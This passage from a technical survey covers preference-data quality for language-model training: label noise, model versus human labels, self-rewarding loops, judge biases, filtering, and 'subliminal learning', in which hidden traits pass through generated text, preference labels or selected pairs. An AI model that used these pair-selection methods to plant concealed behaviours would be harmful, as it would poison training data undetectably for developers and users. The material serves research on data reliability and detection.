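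Results differ more widely on how random flips affect the quality of a model's answers. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), models trained with DPO wrote plans for everyday tasks, and a model judge compared them with plans by Google's larger PaLM 2-L. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 30% lowered the win rate only from 83.0% to 79.6%. Cho and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where the standard judge is GPT-4 Turbo, was 17.1% before preference training, 32.1% after training on the original labels and 25.1% after training with 20% of labels flipped, so the flips removed nearly half of the gain. Cao, Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ten extra percentage points of noise cut win rates by tens of points. Random errors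 can evidently do considerable harm even when most pairs keep their original order, but the amount of harm varies too much between experiments to give a single rule.

### When a crude label works as well as a judge

Some evidence suggests that accurate labels matter less than one might expect. Geng and colleagues took about 265,000 prompts from Tülu 3, paired answers from two small Qwen 2.5 models, and always labelled the larger model's answer as the better one. To test this rule, they also had GPT-4o label the same pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model on each set of labels.

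| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Small-model answers, labelled by model size | 63.4 |
| The same answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, with stronger writers and GPT-4o labels | 63.0 |

The size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs and differed on roughly 52,000, yet the models trained on the two sets of labels had almost the same average scores. If GPT-4o was usually right where they differed, this is a large-scale example of many wrong labels doing little harm to a trained model. This also fits Tülu 3, where changing the judge moved the average score by less than a point.

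The exception was AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels did noticeably worse there, and Geng and colleagues found that its answers were about 200 characters longer. They suspect that GPT-4o preferred longer answers when it labelled the pairs and that the model learned this preference. The answers chosen by the size rule were, on average, slightly shorter than the rejected ones. Scattered errors from a crude rule may therefore do less harm than a consistent bias in a capable judge.

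It still mattered which answer was labeled as chosen. In the experiment with bold section headings, labeling the answer with fewer headings as chosen cut the model's output from 5.9 headings to 1.1, while training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. In a more realistic test, Llama 3.1 8B learned from pairs that matched its own answers with those of a smaller Llama. Its benchmark average rose from 63.9 to 64.3 when Geng and colleagues labeled its own answers as chosen, and fell to 63.2 when they reversed the labels.

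The difference in quality between the two answers in a pair also matters. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every possible pair of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap in ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 14- or 32-billion-parameter one made the trained model worse than before training. Both answers in those pairs were much better than the trained model's own, and training lowered the probability of both. They suggest that the model was unlearning good behaviour.

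They also give a mathematical explanation for learning from weak answers. In a simplified model, a student classifies points and two teachers supply the chosen and rejected labels. Each training step moves the student, on average, in the direction of the better teacher's parameters minus the worse teacher's. The teachers' shared errors cancel, and if the model has many dimensions, the rest is unlikely to align with the student's own errors. For example, teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy can improve a student that is already 80% accurate, and with more than 2,000 dimensions at least 90% of such pairs do so. The proof assumes that the teachers are drawn at random, but real language models learn from overlapping data and may share a student's mistakes, which is the most harmful case in the theory.

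Safety tests suggest that the size rule may sometimes lead to the wrong preference. The larger Qwen model was easier to "jailbreak", or trick into answering harmful requests, resisting 57.6% of attempts on average, against 71.1% for the smaller one. Training on their pairs lowered the Tülu model's resistance from 90.1% to 74.7%, while training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered it only to 79.1%. Geng and colleagues attribute the extra drop to the larger Qwen model being easier to jailbreak. That can't be the whole explanation, because resistance also fell to 82.0% after training on pairs from two Llama models, the larger of which was harder to jailbreak.

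### How much depends on the chosen answer

Labels might also matter less than expected because, according to Pan and colleagues, DPO learns mainly from the chosen answers. They used a reward model to sort the answers to each prompt into five levels, then varied either the chosen or the rejected answer while holding the other's level fixed. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7%.

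| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best / low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best / medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best / high | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High / worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium / worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low / worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

Changing the rejected answer while always choosing the best one moved the UltraFeedback score by at most 2.9 points, but changing the chosen answer while always rejecting the worst one moved it by 10.7. Training on even the low-quality chosen answers doubled the starting score, which agrees with the results of Geng and colleagues.

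In another experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the best answers as the chosen ones and had the model being trained write the rejected ones. The result was 37.6% on UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 35.8% from imitating the chosen answers alone. In a setting like this, preference labels are useful mainly for finding good answers to imitate.

None of these runs used deliberately reversed labels, so they don't directly measure how much a judge's mistakes harm the trained model, but they suggest which mistakes to worry about. If a judge confuses two excellent answers, the loss is probably small because the chosen answer is still excellent. If it chooses a fluent but wrong answer, however, the model is trained to imitate that answer. The scoring bug in UltraFeedback had the same effect.

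### What a fixed budget buys

Model labels are also much cheaper than human ones, so it is fairer to compare the two on equal budgets. Banerjee and colleagues did this in 2026 with three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu model wrote the synthetic conversations and both candidate answers, and Qwen-3-32B labelled each pair using 32 votes. The researchers trained each base model to imitate the chosen answers and then ran DPO on the pairs.

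A human-labelled pair cost an estimated $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. A model-made pair cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarization.

| | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a model-made pair | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
| Model-made pairs for $1,000 | About 98,000 | About 52,000 |
| Human-labelled pairs for $1,000 | 769 | 769 |
| When model-made data gave most of its gain | Within the first few hundred dollars | Within the first $100 |
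| Human data at $13,000 (10,000 pairs) | Beat the best model-made result for Llama and Qwen, not for Olmo | Stayed below the best model-made result for all three |

Judging accounted for about 99% of the cost of the model-made data because each pair received 32 votes. With one vote, a helpfulness pair would have cost about a twentieth of a cent. Only about 8% of single votes on helpfulness differed from the majority, so most of the money went on changing those few labels, probably on close pairs. Banerjee and colleagues did not train on single-vote labels, but the evidence on randomly flipped labels suggests that doing so would make the model only slightly worse.

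At every budget where Banerjee and colleagues tried both sources, from $100 to $1,000, model-made data did at least as well as human data, but its benefits soon levelled off. Olmo got worse on helpfulness, with its win rate falling from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers think the quality of the data set the limit, since one small model wrote every answer and one judge labelled every pair. The benefits would level off in this way if the remaining errors were consistent, but also if the extra pairs added little new information.

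Models trained on human data improved more slowly, and small amounts of it could make them worse. Qwen won 41% of summarization comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 human-labelled pairs and 52% after 10,000. For helpfulness, the best human source was HelpSteer3, whose annotators follow explicit guidelines. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, left all three models worse than before training. Cleaning the dataset did not close the gap.

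Combining the two sources did not help either. The researchers spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on model-made data. Even at the 99% split, the helpfulness mixture had about 1.3 model-made pairs for every human one. Averaged over two runs, the mixtures nearly always did worse than the better source alone. Llama won 72% of its summarization comparisons when trained on model-made data, 59% with human data and 52% to 56% with mixtures. A small number of human labels on carefully chosen pairs might still help, but the researchers leave that question to future work.

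### A model judge measured the result

All these win rates come from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which compared each trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. In the human check of 50 comparisons per task, the two authors agreed with this judge 72% and 76% of the time on helpfulness, and 78% and 66% on summarization.

If the judge made random errors at the same rate for every trained model, it would understate the differences between them. A judge with a 25% error rate would shrink a true gap of 26 points to 13 by the flip formula, which is about the size of Llama's gap on summarization. So random errors can't explain the advantage of model-made data, but a consistent preference for the style of that data could.

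The human check was too small to rule this out. Even if the 50 comparisons had been split evenly between models trained on each source, the difference in agreement between the halves would have a standard error of about 12 points. The authors also used the judge's own instructions, so their agreement with the judge doesn't test whether those instructions favour one source. The summarization instructions ranked conciseness and clean formatting above coverage, and models trained on model-made data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on human data. The shorter summaries may well be better, but only readers who weren't given these instructions could confirm that.

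Using different models for labelling and evaluation reduces the risk of preference leakage but doesn't remove it. According to Geng and colleagues, the Tülu model that generated the data was trained partly on GPT-4o's answers. The judge, gpt-oss, also comes from OpenAI. A second judge, Qwen3.8-27B, agreed with gpt-oss on 84% of helpfulness comparisons and 66% of summarization ones, but it belongs to the same family as the model that labelled the training data.

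The results are good evidence that a developer with a few hundred dollars should start with model-made data, at least for models of this size. They are weaker evidence that the labels were accurate, because the two sources also differed in prompts, answers and number of pairs. The base models also first learned to imitate answers from a model that could already follow instructions, and much of the early gain may have come from this training. Training on the same pairs with some of the labels swapped would show how much the judge's choices contributed.

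## Models trained on their own judgements

Banerjee and colleagues used one fixed judge to label data for other models. In a self-rewarding loop, a single model writes the answers, judges them and trains on the resulting pairs, and its successor repeats the process. Each round therefore changes both the writer and the judge. If the model has become a better judge, its successor trains on better labels, but it can also pass on any bias in its judgements.

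### The loop and its first three rounds

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Llama 2 70B and a small amount of human data. They trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. An earlier version of the model wrote these example judgements, and the researchers kept only those that ranked answers as people had. Each later round had four steps:

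1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer out of 5 three times, and the scores are averaged.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless they tie, and DPO on these pairs produces the next model.

| | Round 1 (human data only) | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
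| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and this version of the win rate doesn't correct for length. The authors also preferred the later models' answers in a blind test on 50 prompts, which makes a real improvement more likely, though people can favour long answers too. Scores on tests with fixed answers fell slightly.

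The judge improved without any new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues think it benefited from the model getting better at following instructions generally. However, they measured the judge's improvement on human-written answers, whereas in the training loop it has to rank the model's own. They also used an outside model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop each round of training, so the loop was not fully self-contained. They expected the gains to level off eventually.

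### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, meta-judge, to the model's roles of answering prompts and judging the answers. Llama 3 8B writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each answer 11 times. As meta-judge, it then compares judgements of the same answer, and DPO trains it on the better and worse judgements as well as on the answers. To keep answers from getting longer, the method uses the shortest answer with a score near the top as the chosen answer and the longest with a score near the bottom as the rejected one.

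The table compares this method with a self-rewarding loop that has the same length control. The win rates are length-corrected and come from AlpacaEval 2, with a GPT-4 model as judge.

| Round | Meta-rewarding: win rate | Length | Self-rewarding: win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 25.5% | 1,943 | 25.5% | 1,943 |
| 1 | 27.9% | 1,949 | 26.9% | 1,983 |
| 2 | 32.7% | 2,001 | 30.4% | 1,940 |
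| 3 | 35.5% | 2,064 | 34.9% | 1,967 |
| 4 | 39.4% | 2,003 | 35.5% | 2,005 |

Answer length barely changed, so length drift is avoidable, but the last round needed stronger length control. Without it, the average answer would have reached 2,212 characters.

The judge developed new faults. The meta-judge preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time before the loop and 98% of the time after one round of training. Within two rounds, the judge's average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers apart. Position bias also grew. When two judgements gave the same score, the meta-judge's rate of picking the first one rose from 48% to 88%. The researchers trained only the writer in the last two rounds.

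The judge showed little sign of becoming more accurate overall. On 170 pairs labelled by GPT-4, the original Llama matched 56.0% of the labels and the model after four rounds matched 57.4%, a gain smaller than the standard error of almost four points. The rising win rate is evidence that the model wrote answers GPT-4 preferred, which is possible even if its judging hardly improved.

### Pairs with one answer worse by design

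A loop can avoid relying on the judge's opinion if the better answer is known in advance. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to train a judge but not the writer. A model answered 20,582 reasoning prompts written by real users. The same model also wrote a slightly altered version of each prompt, and a good reply to that version served as the worse answer, as in some of NVIDIA's pairs for Nemotron-Cascade. If the user had asked how to freeze basil, for example, the worse answer might explain how to dry it.

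The judge, Llama 3 70B, compares the two answers up to 15 times. If it ever picks the answer designed to be better, one of those correct judgements is added to the training set with its reasoning. Otherwise the pair is dropped. The trained judge then makes the judgements for the next round.

| Test | Before training | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 75.4 | 83.9 | 88.3 |
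| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 58.9 | 69.0 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.2 | 85.7 | 91.5 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 78.5 | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| HelpSteer2, human labels | 65.5 | 68.4 | 71.0 |
| MT-Bench, agreement with people | 77.8 | 79.0 | 78.9 |

A majority vote over 32 judgements raised the overall RewardBench score to 88.7. Training the same model on human labels from HelpSteer2 gave 85.6 after one round and 87.0 after four, so training on the designed pairs gave the higher final score. This is strong evidence that a judge can improve without new human preference labels. But Llama had already learned from human preferences, and Wang and colleagues say their method needs a starting model that is reasonably aligned with those preferences.

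Instead of a human check, the method relies on the assumption that the answer to the altered prompt is worse. This assumption fails if the two prompts are so similar that one answer suits both, or if the answer to the original prompt contains a serious mistake. The filter doesn't reliably remove such pairs. Suppose the assumed ranking is wrong and the judge correctly disagrees with it 90% of the time. If the 15 judgements are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one matches the assumed ranking, and the pair then enters the training set with the wrong label.

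Even when the pairs are correct, the judge learns mainly about one kind of fault, an answer that misses the question. Answers in MT-Bench differ in many other ways, which may be why the judge's agreement with people there rose by only about one point.

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on its own judgements of answers about images. To create pairs of descriptions, an 11-billion-parameter Llama inserted errors into its own text, for instance by changing a busy downtown area to a quiet suburb. For questions with short answers, it answered 16 times. If at least five attempts agreed, the most common answer became the preferred answer and a different one became the rejected answer. A judgement was used for training only if the model picked the intended answer regardless of which was shown first.

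Over four rounds, accuracy on the test VL-RewardBench went from 0.383 to 0.452, 0.521, 0.488 and 0.538. Accuracy on a second benchmark rose only from 0.499 to 0.539. The researchers stopped when progress levelled off. Safety accuracy barely changed, from 0.317 to 0.329, because none of the designed errors involved harmful content. On one set of image captions, accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.52, which the researchers suspect happened because its images were more varied than those in the training data.

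Using the most common answer worked better than using the known correct answers, even though the most common answer is not always correct. This was partly because it left more pairs to train on. Lin and colleagues also point out that a judge can pick the right answer for a bad reason, such as style, so a correct label doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

### When the model also writes the prompts

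Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, had Google's Gemma 2 9B create all of its own training data except short descriptions of fictional users, which came from an existing collection. The model played each user and wrote one prompt, then wrote two answers and chose the one it judged better. The researchers trained it on 60,000 such pairs with SimPO. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, rose from 51.1% to 69.2%. Its average score on six tests with fixed answers hardly changed, from 74.3 to 74.4.

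The user descriptions kept the prompts varied. Without them, 46% of the prompts were repeats, and the uncorrected win rate with a Qwen judge was 62.5% instead of 72.3%. Increasing the data from 10,000 to 60,000 pairs of the same kind left the uncorrected win rate about the same.

A second round raised the uncorrected win rate from 74.1% to 86.5%, but the length-corrected rate rose only from 70.3% to 74.1%, so much of the apparent gain probably came from longer answers. Evaluations with several other model judges confirmed that the first round had helped, but the study includes no human evaluation.

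### How errors compound

Yin and colleagues also varied the writer and the judge independently, training Gemma on answers written by either Gemma or Llama 3 8B and judged by either model.

| Writer | Judge | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 39.3% | 56.5% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 74.1% | 70.3% |
| Llama | Gemma | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemma | Llama | 34.4% | 58.4% |
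| Llama | Llama | 34.4% | 59.3% |

The choice of judge mattered far more than the choice of writer. Training also seems to have passed on the judges' different length preferences, because Llama's labels lowered the uncorrected win rate but slightly raised the corrected one. In a repeated loop, the model that has just learned these preferences becomes the next judge, so a bias can grow even if each round adds little.

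A calculation shows how this can happen. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a loop in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability under the current model. If training reaches the best trade-off between this reward and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, the next model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%. With β = 1, the first answer's probability rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This happens whether or not the first answer is better, so the model can improve without any outside information, but it can also end up giving a high probability to the worse answer. A prompted judge can use more than probability, but the same problem arises when it favours what the model already tends to write.

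The opposite problem is that the two answers in a pair can become too similar to provide a useful training signal, because whatever they share cancels in the DPO loss. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the model's internal representations of chosen and rejected answers grow more alike over the rounds, and proves that the training signal vanishes as they do. It restores contrast by taking rejected answers from the original model when those score lower, and chosen answers from a newer version. The Allen Institute did much the same when it added weak models to write answers for Olmo 3.

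Performance can also fall in later rounds of training. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a Llama model trained with a prompted judge improved in the second round, then lost between three and five points on AlpacaEval 2 in the third, depending on whether the win rate was corrected for length. The paper suggests that using the same prompts in every round may have contributed to the drop.

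*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) gives a more precise condition for stability, though for a simpler loop. A small Qwen model answered 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter and earned a reward when its answers agreed with one another. Without a bonus for exploring other answers, it mostly settled on the same letter for every question. A large enough bonus prevented this, but a model that had already collapsed could stay collapsed at a bonus that would have protected a fresh one. The theory predicted that a collapsed model would recover once the bonus reached 0.243, and when the researchers raised it slowly, four runs recovered at or very near that value. Watching for a loss of variety early is therefore safer than trying to repair it later. The threshold is specific to this task and would not carry over to written answers.

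### Hidden traits in generated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that model-made data can also pass on traits that, unlike drift in length or style, a reader can't see. They called this subliminal learning. In one example, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal. The effect was reliable with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in a small Qwen model.

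Papers disagree about why a student model picks up its teacher's traits. One attributes the effect to LoRA, a common technique for training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) holds that the student copies a direction in the teacher's internal activity. In both accounts, the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. A preference label carries far less information than text, so these results don't show that a judge can pass on a trait by choosing between answers.

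### Hidden traits in preference data

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B write five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the model judged the sequences by measuring how much more likely it was to produce each one when its instructions said that it loved a certain animal. The sequence with the largest increase became the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer.

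After DPO, the student preferred the target animal more than a control model did, by 5.5 points for cats and 9.5 for lions, but only 0.3 for pandas. Reversing the labels lowered this preference by 7.9, 3.7 and 1.1 points, respectively. Labels alone can therefore carry a hidden preference, though not for every animal.

This judge compared exact probabilities under two sets of instructions, whereas most pipelines ask the judge to choose between two sequences. When the researchers used the more common method, the effect was weak and inconsistent. With the same Qwen model as judge, students often moved in the wrong direction. Judges already trained to favour the animal did better for lions and pandas but not for cats.

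The effect strengthens over repeated rounds only for students trained to imitate the chosen sequences, though the paper's abstract omits this restriction. With DPO, the gap between normal and reversed labels shrank in the second round, from 13.3 to 8.2 points for cats and from 13.2 to 9.6 for lions.

Choosing which pairs to keep can also pass on a trait, even if nobody changes a label. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) builds on a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects, from ordinary preference pairs, those in which a hidden instruction most increases a teacher model's preference for the chosen answer. The selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction, but DPO on them produces the behaviour it describes, even in different models. The 2026 paper confirmed that training on these pairs increased the trait more than training on randomly selected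 ones. It also found a way to recover instructions that reflect the trait from the data, so this kind of signal can sometimes be detected.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) trained small student models on a judge model's scores instead of fixed pairs. The students wrote made-up syllables or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored each text by how likely the judge itself was to have written it. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, text type and animal pair, two produced too few valid texts to use, and in 17 the judge's preference clearly transferred to the student. Removing only the difference between the scores of judges that preferred different animals eliminated the transfer.

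The effects were small. A typical effect changed the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and the animal named in sampled answers shifted in only two combinations. With judges that favoured rude or harsh answers, one of the two students shifted towards describing itself as rude or harsh, but its implied choices moved by at most one percentage point.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge was a different model from the student, even a larger one from the same family. They did find transfer when the two were the same model, as they always are in a self-rewarding loop. But in such a loop, the judge has a trait that the writer lacks only if something, such as the judge's instructions, adds it. The wording of those instructions is therefore worth checking even when the resulting pairs look harmless.

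## Filtering by models and checking by people

A developer who suspects a dataset contains bad pairs can have models look for them, have people read the pairs, or do both. The cheapest option is an automatic filter, which flags doubtful pairs and then removes them or swaps their labels.

Removing the pairs that a filter flags can raise a dataset's accuracy even when swapping their labels would lower it. Suppose a model has labelled 1,000 pairs with 90% accuracy. A filter with 80% accuracy, whose mistakes are independent of the model's, flags every label it disagrees with. It flags 260 pairs, but only 80 of those labels are wrong. Removing all 260 leaves 740 pairs with 97% accuracy. Swapping their labels instead makes all 1,000 labels match the filter's, so accuracy falls to 80%. The 97% is optimistic, because models share many of their mistakes and a filter can't flag an error it would have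 made itself.

### Thirteen automatic filters

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 filters in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Two use GPT-4o as a judge and flag a pair if the rejected answer scores higher. Six use reward models. Some of these have six public reward models vote on each label, and the others train eight reward models on the dataset itself and flag the pairs where the chosen answer has the smallest average lead. The other five use rules of thumb, such as keeping the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags or dropping pairs whose prompt does little to predict the chosen answer.

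Yeh and Li applied each filter to four datasets and trained Llama 3 8B on the results, first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO. A separate reward model scored the trained models' answers. The table gives the average scores for some of the filters. The prompts differ between datasets, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Filter | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
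|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o as judge | Swap | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Smallest reward gap | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Committee majority | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority | Swap | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Prompts with most tags | Keep | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

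Of the 13 methods, only removing the pairs that most of the committee disputed raised the score on all four datasets. It also raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of training method and dataset, and in 11 of 16 combinations with other base models. Its smallest gain for Llama 3 8B was on UltraFeedback, the dataset labeled by GPT-4, where ten of the other 12 methods lowered the score.

Swapping the labels of flagged pairs usually did worse than removing the pairs. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and found many poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so neither order of the labels is useful.

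They also suggest why the committee did better than GPT-4o, but their explanation is doubtful. They say that when both answers are harmful, a single judge has to pick one and keeps the pair about half the time, while the committee's votes are split, so it is more likely to discard the pair. If six reward models voted at random, though, at least four would disagree with the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would keep more of these pairs than the single judge. The committee may simply have been more accurate.

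Individual scores also need caution. A stricter committee rule, which removes a pair only if all six models disagree with its label, should give a result between no filtering and the majority rule. On PKU-SafeRLHF it scored 3.27, far below both, so results probably vary widely between training runs. The scores also come from a reward model, which may favor the same responses as the committee. GPT-4o gave the majority-filtered models a win or a tie against the unfiltered ones on 65% to 77% of prompts, but because ties count as successes, even equally good models could score above 50%. As Yeh and Li acknowledge, the benchmark has no correct labels, so it can't show how many bad pairs each filter removed or how many good ones it removed with them.

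### Two judges with a veto

In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) used human annotators to count both kinds of error. Their September 2026 dataset is for testing evaluators of customer-service agents, not for training models, but its filter works the same way as one for training data.

Each pair is two complete sessions in which the same agent model handles the same task, such as rebooking a flight. Another model writes instructions that make the agent good, passable or bad on one criterion. For friendliness, a bad agent might be told to be cold and brief. The session with the better instructions gets the "better" label. Two judges then see the sessions in random order, and either judge can veto the pair by preferring the other session. After a veto, the agent tries again with the same instructions, up to twice. The method produced 1,000 pairs for $23.63.

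Six people, in two panels of three, checked 150 pairs from the first attempts. The table counts a label as correct if it matches the majority of the panel. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Stage | Pairs | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 150 | 110 | 40 | 73.3% |
| Vetoed by the first judge | 36 | 14 | 22 | 38.9% |
| Left after one judge | 114 | 96 | 18 | 84.2% |
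| Vetoed by the second judge | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80.0% |
| Left after both judges | 104 | 88 | 16 | 84.6% |

The first judge removed more than half of the wrong labels and about one in eight of the correct ones. The second judge added almost nothing, removing two bad pairs and eight good ones. The same model had also written the agents' instructions, so it was hardly an independent check. Sixteen wrong labels passed both judges, which is consistent with the earlier finding that a panel provides far fewer effective votes than it has members.

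The annotators' average confidence barely changed after filtering, so filtering did not simply keep the easy pairs. However, people checked only first attempts, and 230 of the final 1,000 pairs came from retries. Those pairs may be less accurate, because they had already failed once and each retry gives a wrong label another chance to pass.

The remaining errors also keep the dataset from reliably ranking evaluators near the top. The best of 25 evaluators, Claude Opus 5, matched 85.1% of the labels. An evaluator that always agreed with the human majority would have matched 84.6% of the labels in the checked sample.

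### Human labels that guide millions of others

Liu and colleagues used people much earlier, when building the training data for their Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs include prompts or answers written by models.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Models wrote notes on each pair, including the type of task, how controversial it was, what a user would want and how to judge the answers. Annotators then labelled some of the pairs, using a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. They could consult other models but had to make the final decision themselves. These human-checked pairs are called "gold". Each round then had three steps:

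1. The researchers trained a reward model on the labels that models had supplied so far and tested it on the gold pairs.
2. The pipeline looked for new pairs similar to the ones the reward model found difficult. A gold pair that it got wrong brought in eight new pairs, one that it got right with 60% confidence brought in four, and one with 90% confidence brought in one.
3. Several strong models labelled the new pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in their prompts as examples. The pipeline combined repeated votes from each model and then merged the models' verdicts.

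In the second stage, people read none of the tens of millions of pairs. The researchers trained another reward model only on gold pairs. The pipeline kept a pair if its original label agreed with this gold reward model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the model judges. When the best reward model disagreed with a label, the model judges evaluated the pair, again with gold examples in their prompts. This left 26 million pairs.

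Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over roughly nine months. That comes to about 100,000 labels, or less than 0.5% of the final number of pairs.

The resulting reward models are also useful for training language models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks after being trained to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning from that point lowered the average to 31.6 with an older Skywork reward model and raised it to 40.9 with the new one of the same size.

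### What the human work added

Liu and colleagues tested parts of the pipeline separately, but only in the first round, because repeating all eight rounds would have taken too long. Each figure below is a change in a reward model's average benchmark score.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Model labelling without human examples | +0.1 |
| Human curation | +2.3 |
| Adding human examples to the judges' prompts | +0.9 over plain model labelling |

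More data did not make up for missing curation. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the researchers' initial reward model. With only about 290,000 curated pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

A second experiment shows that the apparent advantage of people over models in these results depends greatly on how the people work. The same annotators labelled three similar samples under different conditions.

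| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, with the models' notes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and other tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The gain of 0.4 points is not clear evidence of improvement, since reward models trained on the three samples already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. A person who reads two answers and clicks on one may therefore add little beyond what a model judge adds. The large gain came from people who looked things up, ran code and questioned other models, so part of it is due to the tools.

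Agreement with the gold labels shows the same pattern. The researchers relabelled gold pairs in four ways and measured how often the new labels matched the original ones.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human curation and similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

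This comparison favours the combined methods because people using model tools also made the gold labels. The annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide, so the gold labels are better evidence of how to judge clear cases than of how to settle differences of taste.

The advantage of human guidance grew over all eight rounds. Reward models ended at 72.2 when trained on unfiltered data, 74.2 when models filtered the data without human examples, and 79.0 when humans guided the filtering. The score rose to 83.0 when the researchers also swapped the labels of discarded pairs and returned those pairs to the data.

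Swapping labels helped here, although it usually hurt in PrefCleanBench. In a human check of the second stage, people agreed with only 60% of the swaps when two older reward models together decided which labels to swap. When the best first-stage reward model and the gold reward model decided, people agreed with 92% of the swaps and with 86% of the decisions to keep a label. This suggests that swapping is worthwhile when the filter is right about nearly all of the pairs it disputes. A set of human-checked labels made this filter accurate enough.

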